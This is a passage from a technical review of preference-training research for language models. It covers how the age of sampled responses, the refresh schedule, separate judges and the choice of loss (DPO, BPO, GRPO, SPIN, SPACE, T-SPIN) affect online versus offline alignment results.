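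An interval of 100 worked well on mathematics but failed on chat. This difference may not be due to the task alone, because the two sets of runs also used different settings. On chat, β was 0.01 instead of 0.1, the reference model stayed fixed, and the optimiser's epsilon constant was 10,000 times smaller.

Epsilon matters because Adam, the optimiser, divides each parameter's step by an estimate of the typical gradient size, plus epsilon. When epsilon is tiny, even a very small gradient can produce a nearly full-sized step. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO training often diverged suddenly and that a larger epsilon made this less common. A smaller β also slows saturation. At a log-ratio difference of 50 nats, a pair has a weight of 0.38 at β = 0.01, against 0.007 at β = 0.1, so a stale pair keeps changing the policy for much longer at the smaller β. The chat limit may therefore depend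 as much on these settings as on the chat task.

Fully online DPO, the freshest schedule, could also fail. On mathematics with a fixed reference model, responses became far too short and the reward on held-out problems fell. At the start of training, the model's short responses were more likely to be correct than its long ones, which probably pushed it toward shorter responses. A higher training speed made this failure more likely. When the reference model moved with the sampling model and training stayed stable, responses gradually grew longer.

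Variety also declined. On mathematics, entropy dropped sharply in every refreshed run, meaning that the model spread probability less evenly over possible next tokens. The offline run showed no such drop, but its entropy was measured on the starting model's responses, so the measurements couldn't have revealed one. Adding a loss term that rewards entropy did not reliably keep entropy stable.

Chosen responses commonly lose probability in offline training, but they lost little in the refreshed mathematics runs. An extra term designed to keep that probability up did not help. Ren and Sutherland had seen large falls with pairs written by other models and people.

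### Summarisation from 1 to 64 batches

Noukhovitch and colleagues covered more of the range between fresh and stale training pairs, using summaries of Reddit posts. They used a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters as a stand-in for human opinion. They relabelled an existing set of comparisons with this "gold" model, trained a smaller reward model on the new labels, and used the smaller model to score the policy's summaries during training. They then used the gold model to compare the policy's summaries with human-written ones, so that exploiting mistakes in the smaller model would not improve a policy's final results.

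The number of mini-batches generated at a time, N, ran from 1 to 64, so the oldest responses had an age of 63 updates.

With PPO, the win rate fell as N rose, though N = 1 and N = 2 gave similar results. The researchers also measured how far each policy had drifted from the starting model, using that model's perplexity, which is higher when it assigns the summaries lower probability. Plotted against drift, the win rates for every N lay on roughly the same curve, but runs with older responses had moved less far along it when training stopped. For PPO on this task, stale data slowed learning without worsening the trade-off between quality and drift. If that holds generally, a comparison after a fixed number of updates partly measures how fast each run learns, and some stale runs could reach the same win rate with more training.

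Old responses harmed Online DPO less than PPO or RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. PPO was the best method when every response was fresh, but both PPO and RLOO lost much of their advantage as N increased. Online DPO achieved a higher win rate with less drift at N = 4 and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64.

DPO uses two responses to each prompt, while the other two methods used one, so the extra response might have explained why DPO tolerated older responses better. To check, the researchers fine-tuned a policy on only the better of two sampled responses. This method also did worse as the responses got older. They suggest that DPO's tolerance comes from contrasting a good response with a bad one. A rejected response can evidently remain useful for dozens of updates, even though lowering its probability risks squeezing.

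Larger policies were also less affected by old responses. At 410 million parameters, the DPO runs at N = 16 and N = 32 ended far from the best combination of win rate and drift, but at 2.8 billion, even the run at N = 64 came close to it. A larger reward model reduced drift for a given win rate but did not make the policy less affected by old responses.

Asynchronous training, which uses responses that are one update old, the smallest possible delay, did not measurably reduce performance. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot based on Llama 3.1 won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, the same as with fresh responses. On school mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% with the delay and 52.2% without it.

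### BPO and the moving reference model

In 2024, Xu and colleagues studied how much one extra round of labelling could achieve. Their method, BPO, also uses the model that wrote the pairs as the reference model, and replaces it in both roles at each refresh. They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Every schedule used the same number of labelled pairs. The table shows how often the trained model's text beat a human-written reference text, averaged over three runs.

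| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 38.8 | 66.2 | 51.2 |
| Offline DPO | 72.0 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| DPO, fresh at every update, fixed reference | 77.2 | 90.6 | 96.9 |
| BPO, one extra labelling phase | 80.2 | 89.1 | not reported |
| BPO, fresh at every update | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.7 |

Refreshing the responses once, halfway through training, closed much of the gap between offline DPO and BPO with the most frequent refreshes: 47% on summaries and 61% on helpfulness. Refreshing more often brought further gains.

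The fixed-reference row separates the effect of fresh responses from that of moving the reference model. On summaries, fresh responses alone added 5.2 points to offline DPO, and moving the reference model added another 12.3. On helpfulness, fresh responses added 8.4 points and moving the reference model added 2.9. On harmlessness, fresh responses added 19.4 points, nearly all of the improvement. BPO with one refresh beat fully fresh DPO on summaries, even though it used responses up to about 300 updates old.

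Xu and colleagues tested whether a better reference model explained BPO's success, since the policy improves during training and BPO uses later versions of it as the reference. They gave online DPO a fixed reference that BPO had already trained in an earlier run. BPO still did better on both summaries and helpfulness, so the quality of the reference was apparently less important than keeping it close to the model that wrote the pairs.

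Moving the reference at every update resets the margins to zero, so saturation cannot build up, but nothing in the loss keeps the policy near where it was before training. Training became unstable when the researchers used a single set of LoRA weights, a small group of trainable parameters added to a frozen model. They had to train five sets together and merge them.

All of these win rates came from the reward model that had also labelled the training pairs, so a policy could raise its win rate by exploiting that model's mistakes. Policies that can move far from their starting point have the most room to do this. BPO's advantage on summaries, where the reference was updated most often, therefore most needs checking with a separate judge.

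Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other losses that use preference pairs, IPO and SLiC. Fresh responses with a fixed reference beat offline training in eight of the nine combinations of loss and task. The exception was SLiC on harmlessness, where the offline version scored 95.1% and the fresh one 91.8%. The three fresh runs had a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

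### Larger models and newer methods

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study on a slightly larger model, but it varies the age of the labels rather than that of the training responses. A Gemma model with 9 billion parameters learned from up to 200,000 simulated human choices. The policy always trained on responses it had just sampled, and a reward model trained on the simulated choices scored them. The schedules differed in which responses the simulated humans had compared.

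In the offline version, every comparison used the starting model's responses. In the periodic version, the researchers collected 25,600 choices at a time between the latest policy's responses, then retrained both the reward model and the policy from their initial parameters. In the online version, they updated both after every 64 choices. The periodic and online versions did much better than the offline one for the same number of choices. Song and colleagues had shown with HyPO that fresh responses help without new labels, and this experiment suggests that fresh labels help even when the training responses are already fresh.

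The study's most striking result, a tenfold reduction in labels, also required a method that chose the most informative pairs to compare. The same simulator supplied the choices and graded the policies. With frequent updates, ordinary online training collapsed after enough batches, which Asghari and colleagues fixed by adding a small positive constant to each reward signal. Online training without a reward model was not competitive. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attributes much of the advantage of iterative training to a separate preference model.

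Most of the other recent sweeps use reinforcement learning on mathematics instead of DPO. After correcting errors in the test set-up, Pan measured GRPO with the sampling model frozen for 64 or 96 updates at a time. Without any correction for old samples, the model solved 74–78% of school problems after 100 updates at an interval of 64. At an interval of 96, accuracy peaked at 73–74% and then fell to between 10% and 28% in all three runs. By then the sampling model and the policy were 7 to 9 nats apart per token, a very large gap. Truncated importance sampling prevented the collapse and gave 76–79% accuracy.

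The boundary between 64 and 96 is not a general limit, because an interval that looks safe in a short run may cause problems later. In a single longer run of 300 updates at an interval of 64, uncorrected GRPO reached 82.2% and then fell to 72.3%.

With a loss designed for old data, much longer intervals can be harmless. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 8,000 updates and refreshed its responses every 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 updates. Average accuracy on five benchmarks stayed between 46.32% and 46.64%. The longest interval still allowed about 62 rounds of sampling, so the result supports infrequent refreshes but doesn't show that a fixed dataset would work as well.

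Responses may go stale slowly because most of their tokens remain typical of the current policy. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) applied a statistical test to each token that an older version of an 8-billion-parameter model had written. After as many as 16 updates per round of sampling, 80–95% of the tokens still passed as on-policy. A response with hundreds of tokens can still contain dozens that fail, and those may include the tokens that determine whether the answer is right.

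*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives the clearest picture of the trade-off between fresher responses and more training. When a run used one fixed set of responses throughout, 1,259 small updates gave an average of 44.2% on five mathematics tests, while 157 larger updates gave 41.9%. The benefit of the extra updates outweighed the harm from the responses becoming more out of date. A run of 4,096 updates with eight rounds of sampling, one every 512 updates, reached 47.3%. The runs differed in more than freshness, but the paper concludes that occasional refreshes still matter.

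### Cases with little or no advantage

Fresh responses don't always work better than stale ones, because a model has to be good enough to learn from its own responses. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared many training methods on school mathematics. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, an online method scored 32.45%, slightly below the best offline methods, and used 46 times as much computation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and about 49.8% for ordinary DPO. According to the paper, the larger model found enough correct solutions for better responses and better training to reinforce each other. The methods used different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh sampling, but it is consistent with the theoretical point that a model can't learn from good responses it never samples.

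The size of the labelling budget may matter too. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) used DPO to improve predictions of a protein's structure, scored from 0 to 1 on similarity to the true shape. With a budget of 100 evaluations, online and offline DPO scored almost the same. With 1,000, online DPO reached 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57, so extra labels on the starting model's attempts helped little. The experiment covered one protein and no language task, so its results are suggestive at most for preference training in general.

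### How long an interval can be

The table compares the intervals tested in the main sweeps. "Held up" means quality stayed close to the best result with the same method.

| Study and task | Method | Held up | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | DPO, moving reference | 100 updates | never refreshed |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, chat | DPO, fixed reference | 5 updates; 10 on most measures | 100 updates |
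| Noukhovitch and colleagues, summaries, 410M policy | PPO | 2 updates | gradual decline up to 64 |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, summaries, 2.8B policy | DPO | 64 updates | none tested |
| Xu and colleagues, summaries | BPO | 1 update | about 300 updates |
| Pan, school mathematics | GRPO, uncorrected | 64 updates, in short runs | 96 updates |
| Pan, school mathematics | GRPO with importance sampling | 96 updates | none tested |
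| *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, mathematics | its own loss | 128 updates | none tested |

In nearly every experiment, refreshing responses at least sometimes is much better than never doing so, but shortening the interval from a few updates to one helps little or not at all. It is less clear how few refreshes are enough. Xu and colleagues got about half of the possible gain from a single refresh, and four rounds of sampling were nearly enough for Noukhovitch and colleagues' largest policy, but the successful chat runs used 150 or more refreshes. *CoRe* (2026), which studies a system that rewrites queries for a video search engine, reports practical experience consistent with semi-online training closing most of the gap between offline and fully online training.

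The strongest evidence that the loss affects how old responses can get before training suffers comes from comparisons within one set-up. Noukhovitch and colleagues changed only the training method and found that DPO tolerated response ages that badly hurt PPO. Pan added importance sampling to GRPO, which prevented a collapse. The evidence that the limit also depends on the task is weaker, because Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics and chat runs also used different optimiser settings.

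Few results directly address the learning rate. Lanchantin and colleagues saw more length collapse when they trained faster, in runs where every response was fresh. Pan doubled the learning rate at an interval of 96 in one pair of runs. The model with importance sampling finished at 83.7%, higher than at the original rate, while the model with the alternative loss finished at 73.3%, down from 77.3%. The effect of a higher learning rate may therefore depend on how the loss handles old samples.

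Comparing these studies by the KL divergence between the sampling model and the current policy, which Pan recorded at every update, would be fairer than comparing them by the number of updates. The finding that larger policies tolerate older responses needs testing at a larger scale, because it comes from one task and models with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

### What the scores measure

The experiments measure quality differently. In mathematics, it is the share of correct final answers. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, it is the preference of GPT-4 judges, and in the summarisation studies, it is the preference of a reward model. A refresh schedule could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

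Improvement on one kind of task may not carry over to others. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained the model online on everyday requests alone, its Math500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both everyday requests and math instead produced a score of 57.3%, along with higher AlpacaEval scores than training on everyday requests alone. Fresh responses keep the training data close to what the policy writes, but which abilities improve still depends on the judge. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, methods that were 19.3 points apart on school mathematics differed by only 0.47 points on tests of general reasoning.

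These sweeps barely test safety. Xu and colleagues included harmlessness, but they tested intermediate schedules only on summaries and helpfulness, so their safety results compare a fixed dataset with fresh responses at every update. Their score is a reward model's preference for the model's response over a human-written reply, which doesn't measure how often the model helps with a dangerous request or refuses an ordinary one. Luo and colleagues counted refusals directly in their work on squeezing, but did not vary how often responses were refreshed.

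## Other explanations for the advantage of online training

Online training usually changes more than the age of the responses. In a typical comparison, the offline run learns directly from a fixed set of labelled pairs. The online run uses the same pairs to train a reward model, which then labels newly sampled responses. A better result could come from the new responses, the reward model or the way the researchers select pairs. The new responses come with no new human judgements, so it isn't obvious why they should help.

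### Five hypotheses about the gap

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested five possible explanations on four public datasets, which covered summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and side-by-side chatbot comparisons from Chat Arena. As in Noukhovitch and colleagues' summarisation runs, a large "golden" model, here with 11 billion parameters, relabelled the original pairs and graded the trained policies. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the relabelled pairs. The online runs trained a separate preference model of the same size on those pairs and used it to judge fresh responses at every update. Both used the IPO loss, a relative of DPO that pulls the log-ratio difference towards a fixed target instead of widening it without limit.

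At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons than the offline ones. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on Chat Arena and harmlessness. The researchers tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline runs but only one setting for the online runs, so better tuning can't explain the online advantage.

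One hypothesis, *data coverage*, was that online training does better simply because it uses a wider variety of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the starting model, settings and data are the same. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared on every dataset except Chat Arena. The responses and labels were identical, so the difference came from when the policy trained on each pair. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, which agrees with the finding that short sync intervals do little harm.

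Of the five tests, this one supports the freshness explanation most strongly, but shuffling pairs has different effects from letting them age. In a fully shuffled run of 4,000 updates, a pair arrives on average about 1,300 updates too early or too late, so half of the misplaced pairs come from a policy more advanced than the one being trained. Shuffling also moves some of the poor responses from the start of the run to the end.

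The *data quality* hypothesis was that offline training does worse because a mediocre policy generated the pairs. But training on the pairs from the strong online policy barely improved the starting model, even though the golden model had labelled them. In theory, the trained policy should have become better than the one that generated its data, but it remained much worse. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the dataset could contain any possible response.

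The next experiment varied which policies wrote the two responses. Pairing the starting model with the online policy from update 800 worked better than pairing the policies from updates 800 and 4,000. The responses' closeness to what the policy in training would write apparently mattered more than their quality. A wide contrast between the two responses did not help when both were far from what that policy would write.

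DPO and IPO train a policy to tell better responses from worse ones, so a third hypothesis was that offline policies lag because they classify responses less accurately. The separate preference models were more accurate, classifying 70–90% of the training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. But a policy's accuracy did not predict the quality of its responses. Online policies classified less than half of the original pairs correctly, yet produced better responses than the offline policies. Making the policy a better classifier is therefore unlikely to close the gap. This result does not settle whether online training benefits from having a more accurate judge label its pairs.

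To test the *loss*, the researchers replaced IPO with supervised fine-tuning on the better response in each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets, but this time shuffled online data worked about as well as fresh data. Order might therefore matter mainly when training also lowers the probability of rejected responses, as the squeezing account suggests. Noukhovitch and colleagues' results are evidence against this, because their policy trained only on the better of two responses did get worse as the responses aged.

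Increasing *model size* did not remove the gap either. As policies grew to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed faster on two of three tasks, so larger policies may depend less on receiving pairs in the right order.

### Half of the gap without new responses

Zhang and colleagues tested the possibility that Tang's classification experiment left open. They trained Pythia 2.8B on about 4,700 single-turn conversations from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. A gold reward model based on Mistral-7B relabelled the preference pairs and graded the final policies. Offline DPO used the relabelled pairs directly. For iterative DPO, they trained a separate preference model on the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy. They then ran three rounds,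 each with a different third of the prompts. In each round, the current policy generated eight responses to every prompt, and the preference model picked the best and worst.

Their own method, DP3O, uses the separate preference model without sampling anything. The model estimates the probability p̂ that the chosen response in each existing pair is better, and the policy learns from this *soft label* as well as from the original one. In place of the DPO weight, 1 − σ(m), each pair has the weight

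$$t-\sigma(m),\qquad t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where α sets how much the original label counts. At α = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At α = 0, a pair that the preference model rates at 70% stops affecting the policy once σ(m) reaches 0.7. With the experiment's β of 0.05, that happens at a log-ratio difference of about 17 nats. If the difference grows beyond that, the update reverses. DPO would keep widening it.

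The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the dataset's chosen responses. For the last two columns, the researchers flipped some of the training labels.

| Method | New responses | Correct labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | no | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | no | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, policy as its own judge | yes | 66.8 | not reported | not reported |
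| Iterative DPO, separate preference model | yes | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |
| Iterative DP3O | yes | 74.3 | not reported | not reported |

With correct labels, DP3O closed about half of the 9.4-point gap between offline and iterative DPO. It took 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO. Two methods that make every label less certain by the same amount scored only 54.7 and 58.3, so less certain labels alone don't explain the improvement, and the information in the preference model's individual estimates evidently mattered.

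Adding new responses to DP3O still raised the score from 68.0 to 74.3. Even when the policy judged its own responses, iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 3.5 points. A separate judge and new responses therefore each account for part of the advantage, which is largest with both.

The experiment is also a weak test of ageing, because neither run lasted long enough for its responses to become very old. At 64 pairs per update, one pass through 4,700 prompts takes about 73 updates, and iterative DPO refreshed its responses about every 24. The offline pairs also came from other models, so part of the remaining gap could reflect which model wrote the responses. The results show that freshness doesn't explain the whole gap, but they don't show how much freshness would help in a run of thousands of updates.

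The results with flipped labels show how much the benefit of new responses depends on the judge. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO by about five points. With 45% flipped, the labels were barely better than chance, and iterative DPO got worse in every round, from 19.3 to 12.8 to 11.3. The final model won only 16.8% of comparisons with the model it started from. A judge that picked at random should have left that figure nearer 50%, so the preference model had probably learned to favour worse responses. Each round then trained the policy towards whatever the preference model overrated. Offline DPO trained on equally bad labels, but it didn't use them to judge new responses.

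### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

It is not obvious why a separate judge would help if it learns from the same pairs as the policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes this puzzle precise. Under the data-processing inequality, processing a dataset cannot add information about its source. The paper also proves that training through a reward model leads to the same policy as DPO if three conditions hold: the policies and reward models can represent the same reward functions, the policies can represent the ideal solutions, and optimisation is exact.

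*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) examines what happens when the policy model can't represent the optimal policy or the reward model can't represent the true reward. Training through a reward model does at least as well as DPO if only the policy model is limited, and DPO does at least as well if only the reward model is. When both are limited in equivalent ways, the two methods perform equally well, but online DPO can outperform both. The paper also finds that DPO needs more data than training through a reward model.

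Swamy and colleagues then compared the approaches on summarizing Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings for each. To make new pairs, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original pairs, and kept the highest- and lowest-ranked. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one, averaged over three runs.

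| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Two passes of DPO on the original pairs | 52.2 | not reported |
| DPO on new pairs from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO on the original pairs, then on new pairs from the resulting policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The paper calls the last two rows "online DPO", but the researchers sampled all the new pairs at once, before training on them. The fourth row is therefore offline training on the model's own responses. With about 93,000 prompts and 128 pairs per update, those responses were more than 700 updates old by the end. Training on them still beat training on the original pairs by about six points at both model sizes, and refreshing during training can't have caused that gain. The last row, which includes one refresh, beat two passes over the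 original pairs by 7.1 points at 1.4 billion parameters but did no better than the fourth row at 2.8 billion.

Swamy and colleagues attribute the advantage to a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. In their account, a reward model can learn a simple rule from a limited number of pairs. Training then only has to search the policies that are optimal under some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search all policies and needs more data to choose well.

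Several results fit this account. On held-out pairs, the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model gave the correct ordering an average likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for a DPO policy of the same size. A reward model of that size also picked the best of 25 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did. When Zhang and colleagues trained on completely random labels, DPO memorised them almost perfectly, while the separate preference model stayed near chance. DPO's flexibility may therefore make it more likely to fit noise in a small dataset.

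A separate judge could also generalise better because it may rely less on superficial cues in individual tokens. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the rewards implied by a DPO policy consistently underperformed separately trained reward models. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute this difference to DPO's heavier reliance on such cues. If they are right, a separate judge could help even on tasks where judging is no easier than writing.

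If the generation–verification account is right, online training should stop helping when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports two tests of this prediction with the 1.4-billion-parameter model. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and another round of training on new pairs raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. The reward model would need to know the hidden reference to judge accurately, and a policy that knew the reference could copy it. The score was 0.354 after DPO and 0.352 after the extra round.

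Both results match the prediction, but they also have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and coverage theory also predicts little benefit from new samples. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help. A more distinctive prediction is that the online advantage should grow on tasks that need long-range planning, such as extended conversations or work by AI agents. Swamy and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

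### Labels, selection and grading

Online runs often use many more judgements than offline ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that online methods may need frequent access to a judge during training, which adds to the cost. In Zhang and colleagues' iterative run, the preference model assessed about 37,600 responses, while offline DPO used 4,700 comparisons. Those extra judgements came from a model trained on the same comparisons, so they added no new evidence about preferences. When a person, a stronger language model or an answer checker labels the fresh responses, each label adds evidence. A fair offline control would use the same number of labels on the starting model's responses. Asghari and colleagues matched the number of simulated human choices, and frequent relabelling still performed better.

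The quality of the judge matters as well as the number of labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) replaced the reward model in online DPO with a "weak teacher", and performance dropped substantially. Both judges had about half a billion parameters, so size alone can't explain the drop. The teacher had learned from offline responses that differed noticeably from the policy's own, which may have made its labels unreliable on fresh responses.

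Using the same judge in both runs removes one difference between them, but fresh responses may still not do better. *CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO on Danish tasks with one reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 by step 200, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting score. The paper attributes the difference to a feedback loop in which online training amplifies the reward model's biases. An offline policy can't adapt its responses to the judge, because the judge labels the data only once.

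Selecting the best and worst of many responses creates a further difference, because it widens the gap in quality within each pair. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst of n responses is:

| Responses sampled | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Compared with two responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.0 times |
| 8 | 2.85 | 2.5 times |
| 25 | 3.93 | 3.5 times |

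Zhang and colleagues' new pairs would therefore have about two and a half times the gap of ordinary pairs from the same policy, and Swamy and colleagues' about three and a half times. The real gaps are smaller because the judge makes mistakes. Selecting for a wide gap makes the label more likely to be correct, but it also favors responses that the judge has badly overrated or underrated. To separate this effect from freshness, the offline run needs pairs that the same judge selected in the same way from the starting model's responses.

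Finally, one of Swamy and colleagues' tests shares a weakness with the BPO experiments, because the same judge labelled the training pairs and graded the result. With GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO scored 56.8% when trained on pairs sampled from the fine-tuned model, compared with 49.7% on the original human-labelled pairs. Some of that gain may reflect GPT-4o's preferences. In their main comparison, however, they also measured how well the policies met the training objective, without using GPT-4o, and the online policies still did better.

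### An experiment that would isolate sample age

Noukhovitch and colleagues came close to isolating age, because they used the same reward model at every sync interval and a separate one for grading. But each of their runs with an interval above one mixed responses of different ages. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) offers a useful model for the other controls. It compares ways of choosing pairs for online DPO while fixing the prompts, starting model, labelling budget and training budget, and it uses a separate judge for evaluation. An experiment on age could keep the same controls and choose pairs identically in every run:

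1. Train one policy online for 1,000 updates and save a copy after each update.
2. Start several runs from the final copy, with the same prompts, loss, learning rate and fixed reference model. In each run, let the sampling model trail the policy by a constant 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 updates.
3. At every update, have the sampling model write two new responses to each prompt. This way no run repeats a pair, and all runs pay for the same amount of sampling.
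4. Label every pair with one judge that is equally reliable on old and new responses. An answer checker would suit mathematics, and a gold reward model could stand in for people on other tasks. Keep the number of usable pairs per update equal.
5. Grade the policies on unseen prompts with a different judge, and repeat each run with several random seeds.

If quality fell steadily as the lag increased, the age of the training pairs would be the cause, since lag would be the only thing the developer varied between runs. If quality stayed level up to a lag of 1,000, the advantage of online training in other studies would more likely come from their judges, labels or selection methods.

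The two responses in an older pair might also differ more or less in quality than those in a fresh pair. A second set of runs could match old and fresh pairs on reward gap. If the harm from age then disappeared, the cause would be the difference in reward gap rather than the policy having moved away from the old pairs. Repeating the experiment at another learning rate would show whether the harm depends on the number of updates or on the KL divergence between the sampling model and the policy. The researchers should also compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because some stale runs may only be learning more slowly.

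## When older or borrowed rejected responses work as well or better

Refreshing a pair keeps it close to what the policy writes, but it also improves the rejected response. If the chosen response doesn't improve as quickly, the two become more alike and the judge has fewer differences to compare. This *vanishing contrast* is one reason several teams have kept old rejected responses or borrowed them from other models.

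### When the two responses become alike

SPIN is especially exposed to this problem, because the dataset's answer always stays the chosen response while the latest model writes the rejected one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, examine the limiting case, in which the model reproduces the dataset's answer word for word. Both log-ratios in the SPIN loss are then the same number, a, so

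$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a-a]\big)=-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2\approx 0.69$$

Every possible policy has this loss, so the gradient is zero. Resetting the reference model reverses saturation but does not help here, because the pair still has a weight of one half and the gradients of the two log-probabilities cancel.

Wang and colleagues attribute SPIN's instability to this constant loss, under which every policy is equally good. Their argument is strictly true only when the two responses are identical. If the model merely writes as well as the dataset, the responses usually still differ, and any margin the policy learns between them raises the average loss. The current policy is then the best one, and in practice only the noise from a limited number of pairs remains.

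Their own method, SPACE, scores the two responses separately. With y_h for the dataset's answer, y_t for the model's response, π_t for the model that wrote it and equal numbers of each, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPACE}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_h\mid x)}\right)-\log\sigma\!\left(-\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_t\mid x)}\right)$$

When the two responses are identical, this loss becomes −log σ(a) − log σ(−a), which is lowest at a = 0. The policy still learns nothing new from the pair, but the loss now penalizes drift. The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks for Mistral-7B, trained on 50,000 dataset answers with new rejected responses in each round.

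| Method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

SPIN's decline after round 3 fits a vanishing contrast between chosen and rejected responses, but its dip in round 2 came too early for that explanation. SPACE was also 1.7 points ahead of SPIN after round 1, when the rejected responses in both runs came from the starting model, so its better loss helped before the contrast could vanish.

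None of this counts against refreshing. SPACE kept improving on refreshed responses, whereas its score levelled off below the round 2 score when it made extra passes over the first round's responses. Sampling three times as many responses from the starting model came closer, scoring 51.25 after one round. But that round took 11.3 hours of generation and training, compared with 8.1 hours for two ordinary rounds, so improving the model by refreshing took less time.

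### Keeping the first model's failures

A developer can also preserve the contrast by keeping some rejected responses from the starting model. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, do this in a method called T-SPIN. The starting model writes one response, y_0, to every prompt, and the developer reuses it in every later round. The loss then contains two comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid x)}{\pi(y_t\mid x)}\right)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x)}{\pi(y_0\mid x)}\right)$$

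The first term trains the policy to favor the dataset's answer over the latest model's response. The second trains it to favor the latest response over the starting model's, which still gives the policy something to learn if the first contrast disappears. The experiments used α = 1 and λ = 0.1, except in the first round, where λ = 0 because both responses came from the same model. T-SPIN also drops the reference model, so the table includes a version without the reference model or old responses. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks for Zephyr-7B, which scored 38.56 before training.

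| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN without old responses | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

The old responses gave a 1.7-point advantage by the last round, but the timing fits poorly with the vanishing-contrast explanation. If contrast faded round by round, old responses should help more and more. Instead, their advantage was largest in round 2, at 3.1 points, and most of that came from two benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of following instructions. The version without old responses also levelled off instead of declining. T-SPIN therefore shows that adding old failures to fresh ones can help, though perhaps not for the reason its designers give.

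Older rejected responses may also help explain why SPIN kept improving in Chen and colleagues' original experiments. Those experiments reused the previous iteration's pairs, while the T-SPIN comparison gave SPIN only new responses. However, the original runs also changed other settings late in training.

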